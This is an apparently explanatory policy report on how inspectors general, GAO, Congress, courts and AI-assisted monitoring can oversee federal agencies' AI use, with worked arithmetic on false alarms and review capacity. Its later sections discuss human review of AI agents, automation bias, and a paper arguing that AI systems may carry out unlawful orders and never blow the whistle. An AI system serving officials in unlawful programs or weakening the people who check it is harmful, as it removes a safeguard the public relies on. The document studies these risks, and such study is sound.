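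*Slaughter* does not directly settle the inspectors general's claim, because they never had protection from dismissal without cause. The government can argue that even a 30-day delay interferes with the president's power. The dismissed officials can reply that a president who must first explain a removal can still carry it out. The Clearinghouse still listed their case as ongoing in the summer of 2026. Even if they win, the protection will be weak, since a president only has to write a letter and wait a month. *Slaughter* also makes it much harder for Congress to protect the head of any new AI regulator in the executive branch.

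Critical audits of AI have continued since the dismissals. Trump nominated new inspectors general for the VA and the SBA, and both inspector general offices published critical reports in 2026. The SBA's inspector general challenged a fraud crackdown that the agency was publicly promoting. These reports are encouraging, but we can't tell from them whether inspectors general chose not to start other audits out of caution.

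GAO is less exposed because it belongs to the legislative branch. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, whose removal requires impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress.

### Congress

Congress can turn an auditor's advice into a legal duty. In May 2026, after GAO criticized the SBA's reporting, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill to require a yearly report on the agency's AI use. The *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would also require the SBA's administrator to take whatever actions are necessary to implement GAO's recommendations. Passing such a law is slow, though, and Congress could not do it for every overdue recommendation.

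A hearing is quicker, and it lets a committee ask a named official in public why the fraud threshold is 80 and when the agency will change it. An official who doesn't know will usually have to find out and send a written answer. Hearings work best when a member has an audit or a leaked document to ask about, because officials tend to answer general questions about responsible AI vaguely.

Congress can also use appropriations, the laws that fund agencies, to forbid an agency to spend money on a system or to require a report on it as a condition of funding. This power is weaker when the AI costs almost nothing. If a company offers an agency a chatbot for a dollar, Congress has no large budget line to cut and would have to prohibit the agency from using it.

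If an agency refuses to provide documents, a committee can issue a subpoena. The majority party controls most subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can outlast the two-year Congress that issued it.

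Members of the minority party can ask GAO for an audit. The two House Democrats who requested the IRS audit, Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez, were in the minority throughout and could not have forced the agency to produce documents on their own.

### The courts

Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act and gets no answer within 20 working days can generally sue the agency. The court can examine disputed documents privately and order the agency to release them. Agencies can still withhold classified material, some law enforcement techniques and trade secrets, so disputes often involve vendors' confidentiality claims.

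Courts can also review individual decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The agency has to produce the record behind the action, and an AI model's score is a poor reason for a decision if nobody can explain what the score means.

A lawsuit uncovered how Idaho set the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The state used a formula, and some of these adults received notices that their budgets would fall, with no usable explanation. They sued in 2012 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, but the court required it to disclose how the formula worked.

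The plaintiffs' experts then found serious statistical flaws. The state had discarded most of its sample records as incomplete or unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the method was arbitrary enough to violate due process, and ordered the state to fix it.

Idaho's formula was much simpler than a modern AI model, which made it easier for the experts to find the flaws. The plaintiffs also had a notice that their budgets had been cut, while the disability applicant has only a late payment. If she sued, the agency could argue that the two-month review was a preliminary step and not yet a decision a court could examine. She could claim unreasonable delay, but two months is short for such cases, and she would probably have her money before the judge ruled.

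The Idaho plaintiffs waited about four years for their ruling, and most people who receive a wrong score will never find a lawyer. A court also reviews only the dispute before it, so a ruling against one agency's formula doesn't require other agencies to test theirs.

### Defense and intelligence uses

Most of these checks are weaker when AI is part of military or intelligence work. The rules depend on both the agency and the system:

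| AI use | Public inventory | OMB's minimum practices | Main outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use at a civilian agency | Yes | Yes, if high-impact | Inspector general, GAO, Congress, courts |
| Ordinary use at the Defense Department, such as hiring | No | Yes, if high-impact | The same |
| National security system at any agency | No | No; separate rules apply | People with security clearances in the same offices |
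| Use by an intelligence agency | No | No; separate rules apply | Inspector general and the intelligence committees; GAO to a limited extent |

The lack of a public inventory affects auditors as well as the public. When GAO counted agencies' generative AI uses for a 2025 report, it left out the Defense Department, which files no inventory. GAO could ask defense officials about their difficulties with AI, but it had no list of the department's uses comparable to other agencies' inventories.

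The Defense Department has tried to compile an internal list of its AI activities. In its 2022 report *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*, GAO found that the department's first inventory had gaps, including the exclusion of classified activities. Officials planned to fix the gaps in phases, but GAO found no overall plan that included all the requirements and milestones. The department may have improved its list in the more than four years since that finding, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

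President Biden issued separate rules for national security AI in October 2024, in a memorandum and an accompanying framework. The framework prohibited certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, human oversight and a yearly internal inventory. Agencies also had to appoint Chief AI Officers and governance boards. Some of these requirements were similar to those for civilian AI, but they did not include publication.

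It is unclear whether the framework and its safeguards are still in force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's main AI order did not by itself cancel the separate national security memorandum. But Trump also ordered a review of policies that resulted from the revoked order, and his June 2026 directive on national security AI may have replaced some or all of the framework.

Congress has imposed other reporting duties. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report each year, through 2029, on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Neither duty gives Congress a complete list of AI uses, because the first covers only one kind of weapon and the second lets the agencies judge how much technical detail the committees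 need.

Secrecy also limits auditors. The secretary of defense can stop an audit by the department's inspector general to protect national security, though the inspector general must then notify Congress. GAO can normally sue an agency for records, but not for records about foreign intelligence activities, so it depends partly on intelligence agencies' cooperation.

### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes two problems that make each other harder to deal with. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its developers may be unable to explain. The outer box is the secrecy around national security agencies.

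Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to choose which intercepted messages its analysts read first. The people who wrote the messages don't know about the model, so they can't complain or sue. A senator on the intelligence committee may know the program exists, but can't bring in an ordinary university expert to examine it. If the senator asks why the model favors certain messages, the analysts may not know.

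Cleared legislators, inspectors general and government lawyers oversee secret programs on the public's behalf. Deeks argues that AI makes this oversight less reliable because the overseers may not understand the systems they are supposed to check. Officials may then find it harder to show that a program is lawful and effective, justify its results, and say who is responsible for a mistake.

One remedy Deeks proposes is for Congress to create a process for the riskiest national security uses of AI, similar to the one for covert action. Before the CIA carries out a covert operation, the president must approve it in a written finding, and the administration must notify the intelligence committees. Deeks also looks to less traditional checks, including technology companies, which know how their models work, and foreign allies, which can refuse to share intelligence or to operate alongside systems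 they distrust.

The covert-action model has the advantage of making a senior person answerable in writing before anything goes wrong, but it would be harder to apply to AI. A covert operation is a fairly distinct event, while an agency may build AI into hundreds of ordinary tools and change them every month. Congress would have to define which uses required approval, and agencies could dispute the definition, as civilian agencies do with the phrase "a principal basis." The committees would also need technical staff with clearances to evaluate the notices they received.

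Companies are an uncertain check because they also want the contracts. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the models it buys leaves companies less room to set their own limits. Allies are more independent, but they too keep their concerns secret, so the public might never learn that an ally had objected.

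## How AI tools could help officials monitor agencies

Overseers often have more records than they can read. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, had thousands of contract documents that nobody had checked for AI. AI tools could help a small staff read such files, compare them with the inventory and choose which cases to investigate. The tools are most useful for finding things that are fairly common and easy to verify, such as an AI product that a bureau bought but never reported. They are much less useful for finding misconduct in employees' messages, because it is so rare that even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms.

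### The five steps of monitoring

| Step | What ordinary software does | What AI adds | Data access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Copies files and logs on a schedule | Turns scanned pages, recordings and free text into searchable data | Contract files, the inventory, network and system logs |
| Match records to systems and offices | Joins records that share a number or an exact name | Suggests that differently worded records describe the same system | Contract numbers, product names, a current list of offices |
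| Flag anomalies | Applies fixed rules, such as "contract but no inventory entry" | Finds unusual patterns for which nobody wrote a rule | Past records that show normal activity, and confirmed cases for testing |
| Summarize | Fills in a template with dates and totals | Drafts a short account of a long file | The whole file, so that a reader can check the summary against it |
| Send the case to someone who can act | Follows a fixed list and tracks deadlines | Very little | An up-to-date record of who can change or stop each system |

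Suppose the vendor of the disability agency's claims software adds a fraud score in a routine update and calls it "smart triage." A monitoring program collects the vendor's release notes, and a language model flags the feature as probably machine learning. The program matches the notes to the claims bureau's contract and finds no inventory entry for the score. It then drafts half a page for the Chief AI Officer, quoting the release notes. An employee still has to check whether the feature is AI and whether the bureau has turned it on.

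Matching errors are especially troublesome because every later step depends on the match. If the program links the release notes to the wrong bureau, the Chief AI Officer will receive a well-written summary of a problem that doesn't exist.

Some organizations already use software to flag anomalies on a large scale. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) notes that FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, runs 600 billion transactions a day through surveillance algorithms. The Office of Personnel Management's AI strategy describes a more modest pilot, in which AI helps the agency's security staff analyze logs and detect threats. Matching contracts with inventory entries is harder because they are much less uniform than financial transactions and computer logs, which have fairly regular formats.

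Software helps least with the last step. A program could remind the disability agency's AI official that the analyst's report had gone unanswered for 60 days, but someone would still need the authority to change the threshold.

### Finding AI on networks and in purchase records

An agency can look for unreported AI in its network logs, which show the outside services that its computers contact. Ordinary software can compare those services with a list of known chatbots. This would reveal that someone in the claims office used a public chatbot, but not necessarily why. It would miss a chatbot used on an employee's own phone. It would probably also miss the new fraud score, because the claims software would contact the same vendor as before.

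Purchase records can reveal AI products that network logs miss. A search for "artificial intelligence" wouldn't find a contract for "predictive prioritization of claims," but a language model would probably identify it as AI. Purchase records don't cover free tools, though, and an old contract may not mention an AI feature that the vendor added later.

Agencies faced a similar problem when they searched for telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies, which a 2018 law bars them from buying. In 2026 GAO reviewed how six departments searched. All six checked their hardware inventories and scanned their networks. Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury also searched purchase records, and only the Defense Department carried out physical searches.

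Four of the departments reported no banned equipment on their networks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Agencies Find Little Chinese Telecom Equipment*. The Defense Department found three instances, and the Energy Department found a small amount. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan may leave out classified networks and some manufacturers won't disclose where their components come from. An agency looking for AI inside a commercial product would likewise depend on what the vendor would reveal.

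### Connected devices as a test of automated discovery

Agencies' inventories of connected devices, such as building sensors and hospital equipment, are a useful test of how much automated discovery can achieve. Headquarters has difficulty finding out which devices its offices have installed, as it does with AI, though most of the devices are not AI systems.

OMB required large civilian agencies to complete their first device inventories by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), published on September 30, reports how far 22 of them had got two years after that deadline:

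| Requirement | Agencies that met it |
|---|---|
| Establish an inventory | 15 |
| Maintain it | 11 |
| Include all the required information about each device | 10 |
| All three | 7 |

The best evidence that better software can improve monitoring comes from the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Its new hardware management system found more than 160 connected devices that the old one had not reported, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). That figure does not show what share of the department's devices the old system had missed, or how many the new one still misses. ExecutiveGov also doesn't describe the new system as AI, so the improvement may have come from ordinary software.

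NASA officials told GAO that they knew of no discovery tool that could reliably distinguish ordinary computers from connected devices and from equipment that controls physical processes. Some tools also send queries to each device, which can disrupt sensitive systems. NASA still met all three requirements, so its staff presumably did some of the classification themselves.

AI uses would probably be even harder to tell apart. A scanner might show that an office connects to a language model, but not whether the office uses it to translate a leaflet or to evaluate disability claims. OMB's rules treat those uses very differently, and someone would usually have to ask the office which it was.

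Better discovery tools would not remove the other causes of delay. The Labor Department blamed limited resources and more urgent priorities, and the Justice Department blamed staff turnover. GAO faulted OMB for not issuing guidance for fiscal year 2026, which left agencies without a clear timetable. Automated discovery could probably find many AI uses that agencies have missed, but agencies would still need people to identify those uses and keep the list current.

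### Checking the inventory against contracts and logs

An overseer who relies on agencies' reports can pass on their mistakes. GAO (2024) found that OMB gave Congress incorrect data on security waivers for connected devices because it had not verified that agencies reported the waivers correctly. But checking by hand is slow. When OMB reviewed agencies' policies on such devices in 2023, it held what an official called a "time- and labor-intensive series of meetings," according to Nextgov's *‘Relatively few’ agency policies met standards for IoT security, OMB reports* (2024).

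Software could compare each agency's AI inventory with its contracts and logs every month. Most of the mismatches would be questions for the agency, not proof of wrongdoing:

| Mismatch | Possible innocent explanation | Question for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| A contract for an AI product but no individual entry | The agency listed the product on its consolidated form | Does any office use it for decisions about individuals? |
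| An entry but no contract | Employees built the tool themselves | Who maintains and tests it? |
| A "retired" entry but recent activity in the logs | Staff are retrieving old files | Does anyone still rely on the output? |
| A "pilot" entry but thousands of daily users | The agency is running a large, brief test | When will the pilot end? |

The first mismatch would be the most common. A program that ignored the consolidated forms would wrongly flag dozens of agencies for hiding their use of Microsoft Copilot.

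Poor records can also make the comparison fail. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), an inspector general's review of the National Archives' equipment records, found thousands of records with no asset tag, assigned user or location. It also found equipment still listed under former employees. If the AI inventory had similar faults, a monitoring program might send questions to people who had left the agency. Officials can use AI to guess at missing information, but they should be able to see which links are guesses.

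Agencies may soon have better logs to compare. Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements*, a security vendor's guide, gives November 18, 2026 as the deadline for agencies' logging plans under a new OMB memorandum and July 6, 2027 as the deadline for reaching the third level of maturity. Since these are cybersecurity logs, they may show that someone used an AI service but not the prompt or the decision that followed.

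For this comparison, each agency could send OMB monthly totals from its logs, broken down by product and office, and keep the detailed records itself. OMB or the inspector general could then ask for more detail if the totals did not match the inventory. This approach would reveal a large claims office using an unreported tool, while exposing much less information about applicants and employees than collecting every log would.

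The General Services Administration's internal chatbot, GSAi, might help with some of this work. It reached about 1,500 employees in March 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative, hoped eventually to use it to analyze contracts and purchasing data, according to Fortune (2025). At that point employees were using it for general tasks such as drafting emails, so Fortune's article doesn't show how well it would do that analysis.

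### Reading documents for auditors

Auditors could use AI to read much larger samples of documents. The Department of Labor already has a tool that reviews grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance problems. According to the department's AI inventory, the tool is deployed, saves time during site visits and makes monitoring more accurate. Those benefits are plausible, but the inventory entry contains no error rate or comparison with human reviewers.

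AI tools would probably speed up monitoring. The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI can speed up analysis that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). There is much less public evidence on how accurate these tools are in government audits. The Veterans Affairs inspectors' checks on their own use of Copilot show that they were careful, but not how often Copilot was right, and the hallucination rate they cited for clinical notes may not apply to contracts or grant files.

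An audit office can measure an AI tool's accuracy on the office's own documents, and it should look for missed problems as well as false alarms. If a tool reads 10,000 grant files and flags 400, auditors will read the 400, but they also need to read a random sample of the other 9,600 to estimate how many problems the tool missed. If they read 300 of those and find problems in three, the best estimate is that the tool missed about 96 files. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 280.

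Summaries need a different check because every sentence in a summary can be correct while the summary still omits something important, such as a clause that lets a vendor change its model without notice. Auditors can test for omissions by having someone read a sample of the original files and list the important facts before seeing the summaries. They should also require a page reference for each factual claim, which makes invented facts easier to catch but does not reveal omissions.

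An accurate search can also be improper. *EPA taps AI to assess whether earmarked projects meet Trump priorities* (Willson, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a prompt that told staff to flag phrases such as "climate crisis" in proposals for water projects that Congress had approved. Finding every listed phrase would not have shown that anything was wrong with a project. The agency said it was testing the tool. After the report appeared, a spokesperson said the EPA would not use the prompt to evaluate the projects, according to *EPA now says it won't use AI to scrub earmarked water projects* (Willson, 2025).

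Cost may also limit how much auditors can read with AI, because many AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts expire. Auditors can save money by running a keyword search first and giving only the results to a language model, but the model will then not receive any relevant files that the search missed.

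### What happened with employees' messages in 2025

In February 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed employees across the government to ask what they had accomplished the previous week. Elon Musk, who led the DOGE effort, said he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation, although earlier OPM guidance had called replies to such mass emails voluntary, according to WBHM's *‘What did you do last week?’ email stokes confusion and anger*.

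It is much less clear whether a language model evaluated the replies. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three unnamed sources who expected a model to read them and determine whether each person's work was essential. Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses* reports that Musk denied that the replies would go through a language model. The sources described a plan, but their account does not establish that anyone carried it out.

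The replies would have been poor evidence in any case. NPR's *Federal Agencies Still Can’t Agree on ‘What Did You Do Last Week?’* (2025) reports that officials at the departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy told employees not to respond, so a missing reply might mean only that an employee had followed instructions. Five bullet points also reveal little about whether an agency needs a job, especially when the employee writing them fears losing it.

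A more serious allegation concerned the EPA in April 2025. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees had warned EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source described a similar warning. Reuters reported the allegation in *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* but could not independently confirm that anyone was using AI this way.

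The Guardian's *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy* reports a similar account from an EPA employee, who said managers had told staff in a meeting that DOGE was scanning their communications and that they should be careful what they wrote. These accounts are good evidence that managers gave the warning, but weaker evidence that the screening existed, because the managers may all have been repeating the same claim.

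The EPA's denials were narrower than the allegation. It told The Guardian that it was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries, but the denial did not mention emails or chat messages. It told Reuters that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it in making personnel decisions with DOGE. Reuters noted that this statement did not directly address surveillance.

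American Oversight requested records from the EPA and DOGE, and EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, opened an investigation that also covered similar allegations at Veterans Affairs. Contracts, software settings or audit logs could provide better evidence than another anonymous account.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) requested $11.4 million in its fiscal year 2027 budget to operate a system "capturing and analyzing all employee activity," as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the FBI’s New Push to Track Leaks and Monitor Employees*, an opinion piece. The system would alert analysts to possible risks, such as unauthorized access to sensitive files, and look for unusual behavior on FBI devices. The quoted passages mention "advanced analytics" but do not specify what kind of AI, if any, the FBI would use. A separate line in the budget tables requests 72 positions and $18.9 million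 for work on insider threats, according to the Department of Justice.

The FBI has a legitimate reason to monitor access to classified files, and using similar technology to search for hostile opinions would be very different. But any agency that looks for rare misconduct in a large volume of activity has to deal with false alarms.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 10 show real misuse, such as an employee selling applicants' personal data. Its detector catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It will find nine or ten of the real cases but also flag about 10,000 innocent messages, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged messages will show real misuse.

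The detector's accuracy is not the main problem. Innocent messages outnumber the others by almost 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than real cases. The general formula is:

**Share of flags that are right = (s × p) ÷ [(s × p) + f × (1 − p)]**

In this example, the share of messages that show misuse (*p*) is 0.00001, the share of that misuse the detector catches (*s*) is 0.95, and the share of innocent messages it wrongly flags (*f*) is 0.01. The table shows what happens if *f* falls and everything else stays the same, assuming that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag.

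| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,668 hours |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 49% | 3 hours |

An agency with 20,000 employees who each sent 50 messages a day would produce a million messages every working day. If an AI tool wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the agency would need about 209 full-time reviewers to check the flags. At 0.01%, it would need two or three, but about 10 of every 11 flags would still be wrong, so a flag should not count as evidence of misconduct until someone has investigated it.

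False flags cause problems even when an agency hires enough reviewers to read them all. A reviewer who sees 1,000 innocent messages for each real case may start dismissing flags without reading them properly, and could dismiss the real one too. Innocent employees also lose some privacy each time a stranger reads their messages. If there are too few reviewers, unread flags will accumulate and the agency may be no better informed than before.

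An agency also needs a large test to tell whether its detector is good enough. Suppose a vendor tries the detector on 1,000 innocent messages and gets no false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million innocent messages. The vendor would need to test about 30,000 innocent messages without a false alarm to show with similar confidence that the rate was below 0.01%.

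A second detector could recheck the flagged messages. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep nine of the real cases. But the second check would help much less if both detectors made the same mistakes, such as flagging a sarcastic joke about selling files, and two language models may well do so.

Agencies would usually do better to screen fewer messages. An agency could start with accounts that had downloaded unusually many applicants' files, where misuse might appear in one message in 100. About half the messages flagged by the original detector would then involve misuse. The agency would miss misuse by people whose downloads were not unusual, but it would avoid reading everyone's messages.

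By the same arithmetic, AI is much more promising for checking inventories. Suppose 200 of an agency's 1,000 software contracts include unreported AI. A detector with the original error rates would correctly flag 190 of them and wrongly flag eight others, so 96% of its flags would be right. A bureau could clear up a false alarm with an email or a phone call, and one analyst spending an hour on each flag could check them all in about five weeks.

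## How AI use can make agencies harder to monitor

AI helps auditors read more files, but it also lets agencies produce more of them. A caseworker who handles benefit claims works slowly, remembers unusual cases and can refuse an improper order. When an AI agent takes over this work, overseers have more to check, less time to step in and fewer people to question. However, they may also gain a detailed log of every step, which few human offices have kept.

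### More actions than reviewers can check

AI reduces the work needed to take an action far more than the work needed to check one. Suppose the disability agency uses an AI agent for routine case work, such as updating addresses, requesting documents and placing holds on payments. The AI agent completes 50,000 actions a day, the agency checks a random 2% of them, and each check takes ten minutes.

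Those 1,000 checks take about 167 hours a day. The agency would need 21 reviewers if each checked cases for a full eight hours, or 28 if each did so for a more realistic six, the figure used in the table. The table is also based on reviewers working every day the AI agent does, and it leaves out supervisors and cover for leave.

| Share checked | Checks per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
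|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 42 | 7 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 167 | 28 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 833 | 139 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 8,333 | 1,389 |

A large agency could afford 28 reviewers. If a caseworker would otherwise complete 25 of these actions a day, the AI agent does the work of 2,000 people. Checking every action would use up most of the labor saved.

Reviewing the 2% sample would measure the error rate well but correct few of the errors. If 1% of the actions are wrong, reviewers will see about ten of the day's 500 errors, and the other 490 will go uncorrected. The agency could infer from ten errors in 1,000 checks that the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Rare errors are harder to find. A fault in one action out of 5,000 affects ten people a day but appears in the sample only about once every five days, and a reviewer who sees a single odd case may not recognize a pattern.

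The agency could use the same 28 people better. If 800 of the daily actions delay or reduce a payment, reviewers could check all 800 and use the other 200 checks on a random sample of the remaining actions. They would still need the sample because the AI agent might label a harmful action as routine.

Budget pressure can weaken the review without changing the reported numbers. If each check took 40 seconds instead of ten minutes, two people could do all 1,000, and the agency could still truthfully report that it had reviewed 2% of the actions.

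An AI agent can also write a page of reasons for every decision, which gives an auditor or judge more to read without showing whether those reasons reflect what produced the decision. Logs of AI agents can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to pick out the entries that matter, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the U.S. National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

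### Actions that finish first, and errors that repeat

An AI agent can finish a job before anyone has looked at the first result. Suppose the program manager lowers the threshold for a hold from 80 to 70 at five in the afternoon. Overnight, the AI agent applies the new threshold to the whole backlog and sends the letters, before reviewers open their sample the next morning. Caseworkers would have needed weeks to do this, and some would probably have asked why so many ordinary applicants were under suspicion.

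Speed matters most when the agency can't reverse the effect. Even if it quickly releases a mistaken hold, it can't undo an eviction the hold has already caused. A limit of, say, 500 new holds a day until a person has reviewed the first batch would reduce the number of wrong holds caused by a bad threshold. It would also delay the detection of real fraud, so the agency would need to set the limit according to how much harm a wrong hold does.

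Caseworkers make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague or an appeals officer may notice them, whereas an AI model tends to repeat its mistake in every similar case. The same mistake can also affect several agencies because they buy the same products, such as Microsoft Copilot. If an update caused a widely used assistant to misread a common abbreviation in medical records, the disability agency and the veterans' hospitals could both receive wrong summaries. Each might get a few complaints and treat them as isolated. An appeals officer who used the same assistant might repeat the error.

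AI agents that rely on each other's output can spread a mistake further. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, some agents produce false information after a partial failure, and others accept it as true.

One advantage of a shared fault is that the vendor can fix it for every agency at once. The danger across agencies is plausible, but so far no public audit appears to have traced one model's error through several federal agencies. But overseers might miss such a case because agencies don't have to pool their error reports.

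### Everyone is partly responsible

Nobody at the disability agency had to answer for the fraud score's threshold, and an AI agent can spread responsibility further. If the agent holds a payment because it confused two applicants, the vendor can blame the agency's data sources, the caseworker can say the file looked right, and the program manager can say a person approved the hold, as the policy required.

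AI agents add steps that no person individually decided on, which can complicate the disputes over blame that contractors and agencies already had. One AI agent may plan a task, another retrieve the data and a third carry it out, each with its own log. The international guidance warns that investigators may then be unable to tell which component or design choice caused an error. It recommends that organizations' policies specify who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Australia's government guidance also calls for clear human accountability, auditable records of decisions and central oversight of AI agents through "control towers," according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

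American inventory entries often leave this question open. Das and colleagues found entries describing systems that send errors to a "manual resolution queue" staffed by trained personnel. The entry for Homeland Security's Passenger Security Assessment Model acknowledges false positives and possible bias against certain types of travelers, but doesn't state who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

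### Human review and automation bias

Agencies commonly answer these concerns by promising that a person will review the AI's output. That person may accept the output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. For example, a reviewer may approve a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software raised no alert.

Automation bias can be large even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

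| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged most of the cases with misleading suggestions. The experiment was small, and radiologists may behave differently with real patients.

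Research on public officials is less alarming. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third group were civil servants. They found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This doesn't show that officials would catch an algorithm's errors, because people who defer equally to both would still approve them. The civil servants also took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had probably made them more cautious.

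Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require of them. He argues that requiring human review can make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when it fails. For example, after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 following a facial recognition search, the police chief blamed poor detective work.

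Green's argument is persuasive against policies that merely require a person to be present. It is weaker against review in general, because a reviewer who catches half the errors still helps, as long as the agency doesn't rely on that person to catch them all. Officials working without AI also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between their work and work done with AI.

He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to support its proposed form of human oversight with evidence. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Gathering the evidence would take fairly little work. The disability agency could mix 100 cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they caught. Seeking public approval for every algorithm would take much longer, and that step seems better suited to the riskiest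 ones.

Working conditions also affect how well people oversee algorithms. Green, quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), noted that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Agencies also reported established training for operators of only 18.1% of the high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Das and colleagues. The Justice Department described the training as still in progress in every entry. Veterans Affairs left the question blank but later completed the safeguard fields for many of its uses.

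Review of the final decision can also come too late. The Social Security Administration uses one model to find disability claims that it can probably approve quickly, and others to select claims for closer scrutiny. A person makes the final decision, but by then the models have influenced how long applicants wait and how carefully anyone checks their claims for errors.

Officials disagree about how much human review agencies can sustain. At an October 2026 conference, Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could involve a person at every step. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. Rojas's position seems more realistic for minor actions. But an agency probably shouldn't automate a decision to stop someone's benefits if it can't review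 that decision properly.

Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions too often can weaken oversight. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for agencies, warned against overusing human approvals. A Japanese article about the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, explains that people who see constant requests may start approving them by reflex, which weakens accountability. One alternative is to approve a "flight plan" in advance and stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

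### The loss of human witnesses and three other structural risks

Poor review lets mistakes through, but a president or senior official could also deliberately use AI to break the law. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), argues that AI will tend to strengthen the executive branch relative to Congress and the courts unless lawmakers respond. The paper doesn't oppose government AI as such, and it acknowledges that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. It describes four structural risks.

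AI systems may be less likely than employees to resist unlawful orders. Employees may refuse an illegal order because the law protects them from punishment for refusing, because a later administration could prosecute them for obeying, or because they think the order is wrong. None of these reasons applies to an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to optimize AI systems for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

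Some commercial models refuse certain requests, but the vendor or the agency can change what they refuse. People would still have to set up the system, so employee resistance would shrink but not disappear. An unlawful program that once needed 2,000 caseworkers might need only a few engineers and managers, whom an official could choose for their loyalty.

There is a reasonable case for less resistance. Civil servants sometimes obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, and they have also carried out many unlawful orders. An AI system could follow the law more consistently than people do if its designers built in legal limits that officials couldn't remove. O'Keefe and colleagues treat such designs as a subject for research, and agencies can't yet rely on them.

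**Fewer leaks and whistleblowers.** The public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues write that government AI systems will not do so by default, because agencies will build them to protect secrets. Officials may therefore prefer to use AI for their most controversial work.

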